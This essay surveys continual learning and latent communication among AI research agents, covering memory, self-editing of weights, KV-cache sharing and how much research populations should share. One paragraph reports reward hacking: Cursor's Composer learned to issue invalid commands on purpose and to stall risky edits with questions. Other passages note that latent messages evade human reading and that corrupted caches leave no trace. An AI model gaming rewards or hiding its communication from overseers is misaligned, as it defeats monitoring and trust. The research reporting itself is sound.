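Knowledge stored as written instructions can also be lost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating one small model as it went through three unrelated tasks: using tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. One method left the weights alone and kept rewriting the model's prompt. It raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the prompt for biology. The only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting level trained the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. A third approach, called Cartridges, trains a small stored component that stands in for a long text. It saved computing but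 added little new ability. In the paper's separate test on facts that had changed on Wikipedia, the methods that best preserved knowledge were slow to drop outdated facts.

Some companies already train their models on how people use them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Composer model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a trial with users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often. Every user gets the same model, so the experience is pooled and no agent has a history of its own. Cursor is also looking into versions for particular organisations, which would be a step towards models that develop separately.

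An agent could also edit its weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace that blocked ordinary training. The model could run itself up to 20 times to compare versions. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Much of the change was that the model repeated itself less. On one problem, the original had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Smaller versions, with 4 and 9 billion weights, broke themselves with their edits. In the eight sessions behind the main result, the large model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The gains did not accumulate because each session started from the original weights.

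Two weeks earlier, a group at MIT had published a test in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a much smaller model's weights. The smaller model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on people's earlier experiments of the same kind.

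The weights may not need to change. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the optimists' argument that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a long enough context could hold six months of experience. An agent writing continuously at the Navier–Stokes pace would produce about 650 million tokens in that time, so it would still have to choose what to keep. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The results on updating weights published in 2026 fall short of this, though they come mostly from small open models.

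### What research agents gain from their past

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues tested whether research agents benefit from remembering earlier problems. They arranged related machine-learning tasks in series of three to five. The nine families of tasks included forecasting electricity use and traffic, finding the equation behind noisy data, and predicting outcomes from tables. An agent had 30 minutes per task to write code, run experiments and choose a solution, which the researchers scored on hidden data.

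Each of five agents went through every series twice. In the persistent run, the agent kept one session throughout, with its transcript, code and files. In the reset run, it started each task with a new session and an empty workspace. The model weights stayed fixed in both runs. Qin and colleagues compared the runs on every task except the first in each series, when the agent had nothing yet to remember.

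Their main measure rewards finding good solutions early. It is the score of the agent's best solution so far, from 0 to 100, averaged over the 30 minutes, with zero counted until the agent has a valid solution. An agent that finds its first valid solution after 6 minutes, with a score of 80, and never improves on it gets 80 × 24/30, or 64. If it had found the same solution after 15 minutes, it would get 40.

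By this measure, all five agents did better with a past:

| Agent | Gain in search efficiency | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent / reset | Lead after a quarter of the time | Lead at the deadline | Gain in the solution chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +44.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +26.7 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +18.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
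| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | 6.1 / 8.5 | +11.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +18.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

The persistent agents' average lead over the reset agents, measured by the best solution so far, fell from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 15.7 at half, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. The early lead is large partly because many reset agents had no valid solution after seven and a half minutes and scored zero, while persistent agents had working code to adapt. When Qin and colleagues measured time from each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet's persistent agents kept a clear lead. When they also subtracted the score of that first solution, the persistent agents were slightly behind in every case. Memory gave the agents a better start but did not improve their search afterwards.

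Qin and colleagues tested whether the content of the memory matters, using one series of energy forecasts. The agent began each task in a fresh session with either cards summarising its earlier experiments in the series, the same number of cards from unrelated series, or no cards. Compared with no cards, relevant cards raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points and unrelated cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4 the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. The cards may have helped by passing on general good practice or by setting an example of careful work, but four tasks per agent are too few to rule out chance.

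The cards did sometimes carry real knowledge. On a solar-power task, notes from earlier work led OpenAI's Codex agent to expect a pattern repeating every 96 steps. It checked and found that this series repeated about every 288 steps, so it kept the idea of a repeating pattern but changed the length. Its first solution had less than half the error of the one from the agent with irrelevant cards, though the gap was much smaller by the end.

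Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and the tasks were short. Persistence helped less when GPT-5.6 Sol had 60 minutes per task instead of 15, which suggests that a fresh agent with enough time can often work out what an experienced one remembers. That would be harder in a field where each lesson takes a week of computing. On the artificial datasets, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later task than on the first, which hints that experience builds up.

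### Épi, a researcher built around its records

Longer projects need an organised memory. In *Épi*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system with fixed weights that works on a mathematical problem over many sessions. Before a session ends, the agent writes a handover note on where things stand and what to do next. Its short-term memory holds what the current investigation needs, and its long-term memory holds lessons, dead ends and the reasons for abandoning those dead ends. Code and detailed notes stay in files that the agent opens when it needs them, so it does not have to reread the whole history in the next session.

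Épi also keeps separate branches. For a problem about packing shapes, it might adjust the positions on one branch and change which shapes touch on another. If an approach fails, Épi goes back to a saved version and tries a different approach from there. A different model reviews the evidence and the agent's account of its progress, and a result counts only if it passes a checking program that was fixed before the search started.

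Épi set 120 records in a few days using GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of these, 97 were better ways of packing shapes, some only slightly better. For example, it shrank the smallest known triangle that holds 34 regular pentagons by 0.0445 per cent. Among the more substantial results, Épi narrowed about 84-fold the known range of a constant that governs how many ways queens can stand on a large chessboard without attacking one another. It also proved that a standard method for bounding how densely spheres can pack will never give the exact answer in 10 or 11 dimensions.

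Huang and colleagues did not run Épi without its memory, so it is unclear how much the memory contributed. They compared a lighter version, Épi-turbo, with Codex on 30 optimisation tasks, using the same underlying model for both. Épi-turbo scored 5.4 per cent higher at 64 per cent of the cost. But faster programs score higher, and Codex found the better solution on 61 of the 119 comparable test cases, against 18 for Épi-turbo. They had switched off the independent review for these runs because it cost more than it was worth on short tasks.

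### When two copies become two researchers

The easiest way to make copies differ is to give them different roles, such as telling one to propose ideas and another to criticize them. They still share their weights, so they have the same knowledge and tend to miss the same things. Épi avoids some of this overlap by using a different model as reviewer.

Separate histories can lead copies of the same model to do different research. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, Sonnet received 21 cards of notes from earlier tasks in the series, one of which described a type of model that had worked well on what looked like the same data. It built a model of that type within 9.2 minutes. Given 21 irrelevant cards, Sonnet tried a wider range of ideas, took 21.4 minutes and settled on a different type. Both runs used the same weights, data and time limit, so notes alone can create individual memory. These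 histories covered only a few half-hour tasks, whereas human specialists differ by years of experience.

Changing the weights could make copies differ more deeply, since it affects what an agent notices without looking anything up. Even then, a company can duplicate an AI researcher's individuality, unlike a person's. If an agent spends a month becoming an expert on optimisers, the company can start a hundred agents with its memory the next day. Until those agents develop differently, they don't represent a hundred different points of view.

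### What individuality costs

Copies that share a machine run much more slowly if each has its own weights. On the invented machine in the previous section, 100 copies sharing one set of weights took 20 milliseconds per token, half of it spent reading the weights. If each copy had its own full set, reading them all would raise the time to about 1,010 milliseconds, 50 times as long. Small add-ons to shared weights avoid most of this slowdown. If each copy's add-on were 1 per cent of the size of the weights, reading it would take another 0.1 milliseconds per copy, for a total of 30 milliseconds per token.

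Experience can also hold a researcher back. The Sonnet run with the relevant cards finished with an error of 0.5882, against 0.5431 with the irrelevant cards and 0.5379 with no memory, because it had anchored on a method that suited an earlier problem. After missing a deadline with nothing to submit, Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a sensible rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes, but then followed it too closely. On a later task it trained a modest model on part of the data, made two attempts and scored 0.978, while the reset agent made eight attempts and scored 0.998. Other programs competing for the machine may also have slowed down the agent with the rule.

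Agents that learn through their weights can drift away from what their developers want. At first Cursor did not penalise Composer for invalid commands, and the model learned to issue them on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed because they monitor one model and test each version before release. If 200,000 agents each changed their own weights, somebody would have to monitor and test every one. Gabe Goodhart says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that trust in a model currently depends on it behaving today as it did yesterday.

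The last difficulty is combining what a company's agents have learned. Merging notes means combining the files and resolving contradictions. Merging weights is harder because the effect of one weight depends on the others. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, which both start at 1, and it needs to learn to double the input. One copy learns this by setting u to 2, and another by setting v to 2. Adding both changes to the original gives 2 × 2, so the merged model quadruples the input. Averaging the copies gives 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which is close. But if the copies have moved further apart, with weights of 4 and ½ in one and ½ and 4 in the other, each still doubles the input, while their average multiplies it by about 5. Developers can often merge models that started from the same weights and have changed only a little, but the results get less reliable as the models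 move further apart.

Changes can merge badly even when they are kept apart. When O'Neill and colleagues penalised overlap between the add-ons for successive facts, the overlap fell by more than half, but the model's accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent. The company could instead train one model on the agents' combined records. That preserves more, but the company has to pay for training again, and the resulting agents are once more identical.

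## How can AI systems share information without putting it into words?

Retraining a model on everyone's records is too slow when one agent needs another's result the same afternoon, so in practice agents write messages, as people do. Writing takes time and leaves things out, so researchers have tried passing a model's internal numbers directly to another model. This latent communication works in small experiments. It is harder to say how much it improves on written messages, because the experiments often put those at a disadvantage.

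### What a written message leaves out

Suppose one agent has read a 60,000-token log of a failed training run, and a second agent, a copy of the same model, needs to know why the run failed. For each token of the first agent's message, the model's last layer produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. The model turns that list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and writes one of them. If it gives 55 per cent to a word that blames the learning rate and 30 per cent to one that blames the data, the message will probably blame the learning rate, and the second agent can't tell how close the other explanation came. The second agent reads the message, perhaps 200 tokens long, and computes a new set of internal numbers from it.

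When a model picks a token, it discards information about the other likely choices. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods of latent communication, estimates that a hidden state can hold 1,000 to 10,000 times as much information as the token chosen from it, in line with the estimate in *AI 2027*. But that ratio is for a single token, and the first agent could mention another possibility by adding a few words, such as "or possibly the data". Keeping the message short probably loses more information, because a 200-token message replaces a log 300 times as long, and the first agent must guess which details the second will need.

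Messages are also slow to write, because a model produces tokens one at a time, though it can read them in parallel. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two very small models on one chip. The sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, and the receiver took 32 milliseconds to read it along with the question.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives three requirements for effective communication: the format must preserve the necessary information (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant part (selection), and the receiver must use it correctly (utilisation). Passing internal numbers instead of text raises the limit on how much information the format can preserve, but it does not by itself improve selection or utilisation, which many of the experimental results depend on.

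### What one model can pass to another

The smallest change is to send a blend of tokens. A model converts each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a method called CIPHER, the sender averages the embeddings of possible next tokens, weighted by the probability it gives each one. The second agent might then receive a blend of "learning rate" and "data" in a ratio of 55 to 30. This keeps information about the less likely tokens, but the sender still produces the message one step at a time.

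The sender can instead pass its hidden states, which reflect what its layers have computed about the text so far, but it is not obvious where the receiver should put them. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) found that in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state at the last position matters most for the answer. If the sender's state replaces the receiver's there, the receiver loses much of the information it had computed about the question. In the paper's tests, methods of this kind often scored no better than sending nothing. Passing the states for every position worked only when they came from early layers, which saves little computation.

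The third option is the KV cache, which holds a key and a value for each token at every layer. To write the next token, the model computes a query, compares it with all the keys, and averages the values, giving more weight to those with the best-matching keys. The model looks back at earlier text only through these keys and values. If the software places the first agent's keys and values alongside the second agent's own, the second agent can look back at the log as if it had read it. Many models encode each token's position in its key, so the software has to renumber the positions. Otherwise the log and the second agent's own instructions would both seem to start at position one.

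Agents can share caches most easily when they run the same weights. Caches from different models can differ in shape, and even caches of the same shape may encode different things, so a separate translator has to convert one into the other.

### 328 kilobytes against 17 bits

Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. It stores two arrays, one of keys and one of values, normally at 2 bytes per number. For each token, the cache therefore takes up

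80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 328 kilobytes. The same formula gives 144 kibibytes for Qwen 3 8B, which has 36 layers, and that matches the figure in Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. The cache for a token is roughly 154,000 times as large as the token itself.

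That ratio is almost useless for judging how much a cache can teach the receiver. A model computes its cache from the text and its weights by a fixed procedure. The second agent has the same weights, so it could compute the same cache from the log, apart from rounding errors. The cache for the 60,000-token log takes up 19.7 gigabytes and the log itself, at 17 bits per token, takes up 128 kilobytes, but for the second agent they contain the same information. The cache gives the receiver far more information than the 200-token summary does, but the fair comparison is with forwarding the log.

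Compared with sending the text for the second agent to reread, sending the cache mostly saves recomputation. Liu writes that this is worthwhile only if the time saved exceeds the time to set up the transfer, send the data, and fit it into the receiver. Suppose the second agent's chips can read 10,000 tokens per second, so that rereading the log takes 6 seconds. Over the link between chips in Rossi and colleagues' machine, which carries 450 gigabytes per second, the cache arrives in 44 milliseconds, which is much faster than rereading. Over Wi-Fi at 300 megabits per second, the cache takes almost nine minutes to send, while the text takes a few thousandths of a second.

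A cache carries more than text could if the sender reasoned in hidden states without writing tokens, so that no transcript exists. The same is true if the sender has different weights, because its cache then also reflects knowledge the receiver lacks. Most experiments combine these gains with savings in computing and better selection, so a higher score alone cannot be attributed to any one of them. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) goes further, arguing that a difference in final accuracy cannot by itself establish that any information passed through the channel.

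### Copies of one model

Shi and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement, in which one model gets only a document and another gets only a question about it. The first model reads the document once and, without writing anything, sends the second the cache from 30, 50 or 70 per cent of its layers. A score based on a small sample determines which layers to send, favouring those in the middle of the model and those to which the question's tokens pay most attention.

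Shi and colleagues tested KVComm with two 3-billion-weight versions of Llama on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. KVComm scored 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it sent data from 70 per cent of the layers. Models that exchanged text scored 0.43, but the sender had to summarise the document without knowing the question. When the receiver got the document and the question together as text, it scored 0.73, and across most tasks and models this method did as well as KVComm or better. KVComm reduced computing by a factor of 2.5 to 6 compared with having the receiver read everything.

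In the main pairs that Shi and colleagues tested, the two models were separately fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Agents that have become somewhat different by learning through their own weights could therefore still use one another's caches, at least while they remain close to their common starting point.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, in which copies of a model both reason and communicate without text until the final step. Four copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Instead of writing a chain of thought, each of the first three feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next copy. Only the solver writes text. In tests with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion weights, on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense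 and programming, LatentMAS scored on average 2.8 points higher than copies that exchanged text in a chain and 4.6 points higher than copies that reported to a summariser. It ran about four times as fast.

Some of those gains were small. On the 30 problems of AIME, a 2024 mathematics competition, the score of the 8-billion-weight Qwen model in a chain rose from 53.3 to 56.7 per cent, which is one more problem. With the Qwen models in a chain, LatentMAS fell slightly behind on four other combinations of model and benchmark and tied on two. The gains were also far below the theoretical capacity. Zou and colleagues calculate that unwritten steps could be 236 to 471 times as efficient as text, depending on the model, but in practice the agents wrote a third to a sixth as many tokens, and accuracy stopped improving after 40 to 80 steps. Zou and colleagues also prove that receiving the previous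 agent's cache gives the same result as receiving its output directly. They present this as a guarantee that nothing gets lost, but it also means that passing the cache adds nothing to what the sender worked out.

### When text did better

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran LatentMAS for *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* and got much worse results than Zou and colleagues had. They compared it with text on seven benchmarks and three models. Text did better in 18 of the 21 combinations, tied in two and did worse in one. Zhang and colleagues let agents write up to 8,192 tokens on programming tasks, twice as many as Zou and colleagues had allowed, but that can explain only part of the gap. On the 2024 AIME problems, where both groups set the same limit, the text version of Qwen3 8B got 76.6 per cent in one paper and 53.3 in the other.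 Small changes in prompts and settings evidently matter as much as the choice between text and caches.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, KITE, sends the cache from only one layer, which cuts the data sent by a factor of 28 to 36. To choose the layer, they ran the solver with the full cache, then reran it with one layer's cache at a time and picked the layer that kept the solver's hidden states closest to those from the full-cache run. On one test, KITE scored 23.3 points higher than the better of two earlier latent methods, but it scored lower than text in 11 of the 21 combinations. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, the largest of the three models and the one where text did best.

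| Benchmark | Text: score, seconds | Full cache (LatentMAS): score, seconds | One layer's cache (KITE): score, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 98.3%, 22 | 97.5%, 5 | 98.4%, 5 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 95.1%, 27 | 93.7%, 7 | 94.2%, 7 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 89.6%, 111 | 80.5%, 63 | 88.4%, 57 |
| MBPP+, programming | 79.3%, 132 | 74.6%, 77 | 78.5%, 62 |
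| GPQA, graduate science | 57.0%, 246 | 46.4%, 88 | 49.4%, 115 |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 76.6%, 542 | 46.6%, 423 | 63.3%, 601 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 60.0%, 594 | 36.6%, 513 | 53.3%, 758 |

On easy questions, KITE was as accurate as text and about four times as fast. On the competition problems, it was less accurate and slower than text. These problems are the tasks most like research, though still very far from it. KITE compared better with text on smaller models. With Llama 3.2 3B, it beat text on six of the seven benchmarks, though that model solved almost none of the competition problems by any method.

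When Zhang and colleagues let Qwen3 4B send more layers of its cache, accuracy generally fell. With the full cache, the probability of the solver's top choice for the next token sometimes dropped below 50 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent with one layer. So the extra layers included material that interfered with the solver's work.

Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, report a case where passing a cache worked much better than passing text. They took 100 school maths problems that Qwen3 8B had solved and gave another copy the reasoning, as text or as a cache, with sentences from unrelated problems mixed in. With ten stray sentences, the copy solved 47 per cent of the problems from text and 93 per cent from the cache. This is puzzling because the method rests on the assumption that continuing from a cache is approximately the same as continuing from its text. If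 that holds, the gap should come from how the prompts were put together in the two experiments. One possible explanation is that the sender computes its cache without seeing the receiver's instructions, whereas a receiver that reads text interprets all of it in light of those instructions.

### Sending only what the receiver asks for

Sending full caches also defeats a common purpose of using several agents, which is to divide up a document too long for one context, because all the parts end up in the receiver's context. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents about 120,000 tokens of Wikipedia pages to read, at least 40,000 each, and asked a fourth to answer questions such as how high the highest points are in the five largest American states. In every task with Qwen 3 8B, the three full caches left the receiver too little room to write its answer.

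Their method, CacheBack, gives the senders the receiver's question. Each sender adds the question to the end of what it has read and measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to each earlier position. An ordinary average would favour positions that every word of the question finds mildly relevant. CacheBack gives extra weight to positions that attract strong attention from just a few words, because the name of one state may matter to only a few words of the question. The sender then passes on only the top-scoring positions. Rossi and colleagues compared this with agents that wrote reports, and gave those agents the question too:

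| Model | Text: correct | CacheBack: correct | Text: median time | CacheBack: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.7% | 55.3% | 612 s | 192 s |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.7% | 59.3% | 1,537 s | 193 s |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0% | 59.3% | 603 s | 201 s |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 38.7% | 50.0% | 131 s | 102 s |

Rossi and colleagues started all 50 tasks at once on eight chips, so the times include waiting in a queue. For Gemma and Nemotron, smaller models exchanging text finished sooner but were much less accurate. In a control test, the senders selected positions for an unrelated question about a small-business loan. With a sixteenth of the positions sent, the share of correct answers fell from 46 to 23 per cent, which is good evidence that the gain depends on which positions are selected.

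CacheBack is weaker evidence for communicating without words. It sends each chosen position as a list of numbers, from which the receiver computes the keys and values. For Qwen 3 8B, this list is about 18 times smaller than the cache. Any position that came from a Wikipedia page could be sent as an ordinary token number, which makes the messages another 75 times smaller. Much of a CacheBack message is therefore quoted text selected by the sender's attention. Only the sender's unwritten reasoning steps have no equivalent in tokens. Agents might get much of the same benefit by copying out the relevant passages as text.

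### Training models to understand each other

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one model plans a task and passes its hidden states, one for each token of the plan, to a second model that carries out the plan. A small trained component adapts the hidden states for the second model. The second model is trained to use them, and part of this training rewards it for responding differently to the right plan than to a plan for another task, so that it can't ignore the message.

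On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores described in text, a receiver with 7 billion weights completed 70.5 per cent of the familiar tasks with Interlat and 64.3 per cent when it got the plan as text. A model that Du and colleagues had trained on written plans completed 67.1 per cent. On unfamiliar tasks, Interlat led the text-trained model by only 65.4 to 64.9 per cent. On the MATH benchmark, the text-trained model scored higher overall, by 38.4 to 36.9 per cent, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

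One control test casts doubt on how much the content of Interlat's messages helped its larger receiver, which has 7 billion weights. When Du and colleagues replaced the messages with random numbers that kept some of the same overall statistics, this receiver still completed 64.9 per cent of the unfamiliar tasks, only half a point less than with the real messages. A receiver with half a billion weights dropped from 57.5 to 34.3 per cent with the same substitution. Interlat's clearest advantage was speed. A second round of training compressed the messages to as few as eight hidden states and cut the communication delay by a factor of up to 24.

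Cache-to-Cache connects different models. A small network, the fuser, takes the sender's and receiver's caches for the same text, converts the sender's into the receiver's format and adds the result to the receiver's. For each layer, a learned gate controls whether the sender's contribution is added. Fu and colleagues matched the models' layers starting from the last and trained only the fuser, on 500,000 examples. Their main receiver was Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, which they tested with three different senders. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, it scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than with text messages, and it was 2.5 times as fast by the paper's headline average.

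Fu and colleagues also measured where the gain came from. The receiver averaged 37.0 per cent alone and 41.5 per cent after further training. A fuser that combined the receiver's cache with that of another copy of the same model reached 46.4 per cent, and a fuser with a different model as the sender reached 48.0 per cent. The second model's distinct knowledge therefore accounts for about 1.6 of the 11 points gained. Text messages averaged 42.6 per cent, with no training to help the receiver use them. Most of the lead over text therefore came from training a small model to process a question more thoroughly, which would not require a second model.

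A much weaker sender can mislead a stronger receiver, as it can in text. A fuser also has to be trained on each pair of models, so the training needed grows with the number of models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids this training by taking a weighted average of two models' caches. This worked in both directions between Qwen3 models of different sizes, but the caches must have the same dimensions, and the tests covered only models that divide text into the same tokens. A population whose agents had become very different through their own learning would need many translators or a common format that all of them could learn.

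### Sharing what is in the weights

Copies can also share what they have learned more permanently, through their weights. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued in lectures since 2023 that this gives digital minds a basic advantage over brains. Every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths are useless to anyone else, and people have to teach one another through language. Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about a hundred bits. Identical digital copies can each learn from different data and then combine their weight changes, so each copy gains what all of them learned.

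Companies already have copies of a model share information as numbers when they train large models. Each copy processes different examples, and the copies then average the changes they compute for each weight. If one copy computes that a weight should rise by 0.3 and another that it should fall by 0.1, both raise it by 0.1. Because the copies apply the same changes, their weights stay identical, which avoids the difficulty of merging models that have trained separately. For a model with 70 billion weights, each exchange involves about 140 gigabytes per copy at 2 bytes per number.

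As with the cache, the size of a proposed change overstates how much information it carries. A copy calculates the change from its examples and the weights that all the copies share, so sending the examples would give the other copies the same information. Sending the change instead saves them the work of processing those examples. If a thousand copies each study a thousand different documents and exchange their changes, every copy gets changes based on a million documents after reading only a thousand.

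Pooling changes to a model's weights works better for sharing skills than findings, which agents still keep more reliably in notes. If every change is pooled, agents also can't have individual memories in the weights. Cursor's coding model, for example, is the same for every user.

Distillation, which Hinton helped to popularise in 2015, passes on skill without sharing weights. A student model trains to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. In the example of the failed run, the student would learn from the 55 and 30 per cent probabilities, not just from the words "learning rate". The student can be smaller than the teacher or built differently, but it has to be trained.

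An agent could also share a trained add-on. If the add-on were 0.8 per cent of the model's size, as in the earlier LoRA example, one for a 70-billion-weight model would take up about 1.1 gigabytes, as much as the cache for 3,400 tokens of text. It might hold what an agent learned over months, and it would remain useful after the session ended.

### How far this is from a research laboratory

The experiments used models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, mostly in groups of two to five agents, on tasks that took seconds or minutes. Twelve of the 18 methods in Liu's survey assume that the sender and receiver are the same model. The methods all need access to the models' internal numbers, which outside researchers can get only from models with open weights. A corrupted cache can also change what the receiver does without leaving any sign in the text.

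Liu concludes that latent communication is worth its drawbacks only when agents work closely together and run on compatible models, no person needs to read their messages, and delays matter. A population of AI researchers running on one company's chips might meet all these conditions. The gain in speed would depend on how much time the agents spend writing to one another. Rossi and colleagues contrast agents that read a large body of code and report back at length with an agent that edits files, runs tests and sends a short reply. If an agent spends a tenth of its time writing messages, making those messages instantaneous would speed up its work by a factor of only 1.11.

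Agents exchanged text in the runs that leading laboratories have published, including OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations. These laboratories reuse caches on a large scale to save computing, and several charge less when many requests begin with the same document. None has reported that its research agents send each other caches or hidden states as messages. A laboratory could do this without outsiders knowing, so the lack of reports is only modest evidence that none does.

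## Does a research population do better when its members share everything?

Even if latent communication worked perfectly at full scale, so that every AI researcher in a company could receive whatever the others had learned instantly and with no overhead, the company might still want to limit what they share. Philosophers and sociologists have studied the same choice in human science for decades, and in some of their models, groups that share less find the right answer more often.

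### What sharing saves

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. Testing all 4,000 would use most of the computing power on repeats. A shared list of what each agent had tried or was trying would prevent much of this repetition, even if the agents shared nothing else.

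Sharing also spreads good methods. If one of a thousand agents finds a way to make training runs 10 per cent cheaper, the other 999 can use it the same day. Failures are worth sharing too, though human scientists seldom publish theirs.

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, tested a modest version of this. They gave automated laboratories, each a team of agents, an archive where they could post papers and read one another's. The laboratories had to find ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve more of 500 mathematics problems. Three laboratories with a common archive raised its score from 70.2 to 79.8 per cent, a relative gain of 13.7 per cent. But that gain is relative to the model with no research at all, so most of it has nothing to do with laboratories sharing with each other. The other runs give a better idea of what sharing added:

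| Arrangement | Best score found |
|---|---|
| No research | 70.2% |
| One laboratory, unable to read its own earlier papers | 73.8% |
| One laboratory, able to read them | 78.2% |
| Three more runs of that kind, average | 77.4% |
| Three laboratories sharing an archive, average | 78.7% |
| Three laboratories sharing an archive, best | 79.8% |

Reading its own earlier work raised a laboratory's score by about four points. Reading the others' work as well added 1.3 points on average, or six or seven problems out of 500, but chance can move a score on 500 problems by nearly two points. The three laboratories cost about three times as much as one, and they sometimes duplicated each other's experiments even though they shared their work. They were faster, reaching 76.2 per cent after seven papers where a single laboratory needed 23. If seven is the count for each laboratory, the three wrote 21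 papers in total, so they did nearly as much work as the single laboratory.

### How a well-informed group can give up too early

One argument against full sharing is that it can lead all researchers to choose the same method. In an invented example, a hundred researchers can use either of two methods. Method A has a 65 per cent chance of solving the problem if all hundred use it and 60 per cent if only fifty do. Method B has a 30 per cent chance with fifty. If everyone has the same information and picks the likelier method, all hundred choose A. If they split evenly, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72 per cent. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher called this kind of split the division of cognitive labour. He argued that rewards for being first help maintain it because they give some scientists a reason to work on theories they think are probably wrong.

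In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman suggested that a group can also be kept divided by telling its members less. His example has four medical researchers, A to D, and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better, and only those who use the new one learn anything about it. At the start, C and D favour the new treatment. Each gets an unlucky result, one that has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse.

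By Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies a researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts at 66 per cent, or odds of 1.94 to 1. After two bad results her odds are 0.86 to 1, or 46 per cent.

| Researcher | Belief in the new treatment at the start | After hearing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
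| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If everyone hears everything, all four now prefer the old treatment. Nobody tests the new one again, so nobody finds out that the results were bad luck. This happens 16 per cent of the time. If D sees only her own result, she keeps testing the new treatment, and her next experiment will probably go better.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took much longer.

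This advantage, which later writers call the Zollman effect, depends on evidence being scarce. If C and D each treat 25 patients instead of one before they pool their results, with the same odds per patient, the chance that the group drops the better treatment after the first round falls from 16 per cent to about 6 per cent. With 50 patients each, it is under 2 per cent. The chance is also lower when the treatments differ more clearly. If a bad result has a 10 per cent chance when the new treatment is better and a 90 per cent chance when it is worse, the chance of dropping the better treatment is 1 per cent even with one patient each.

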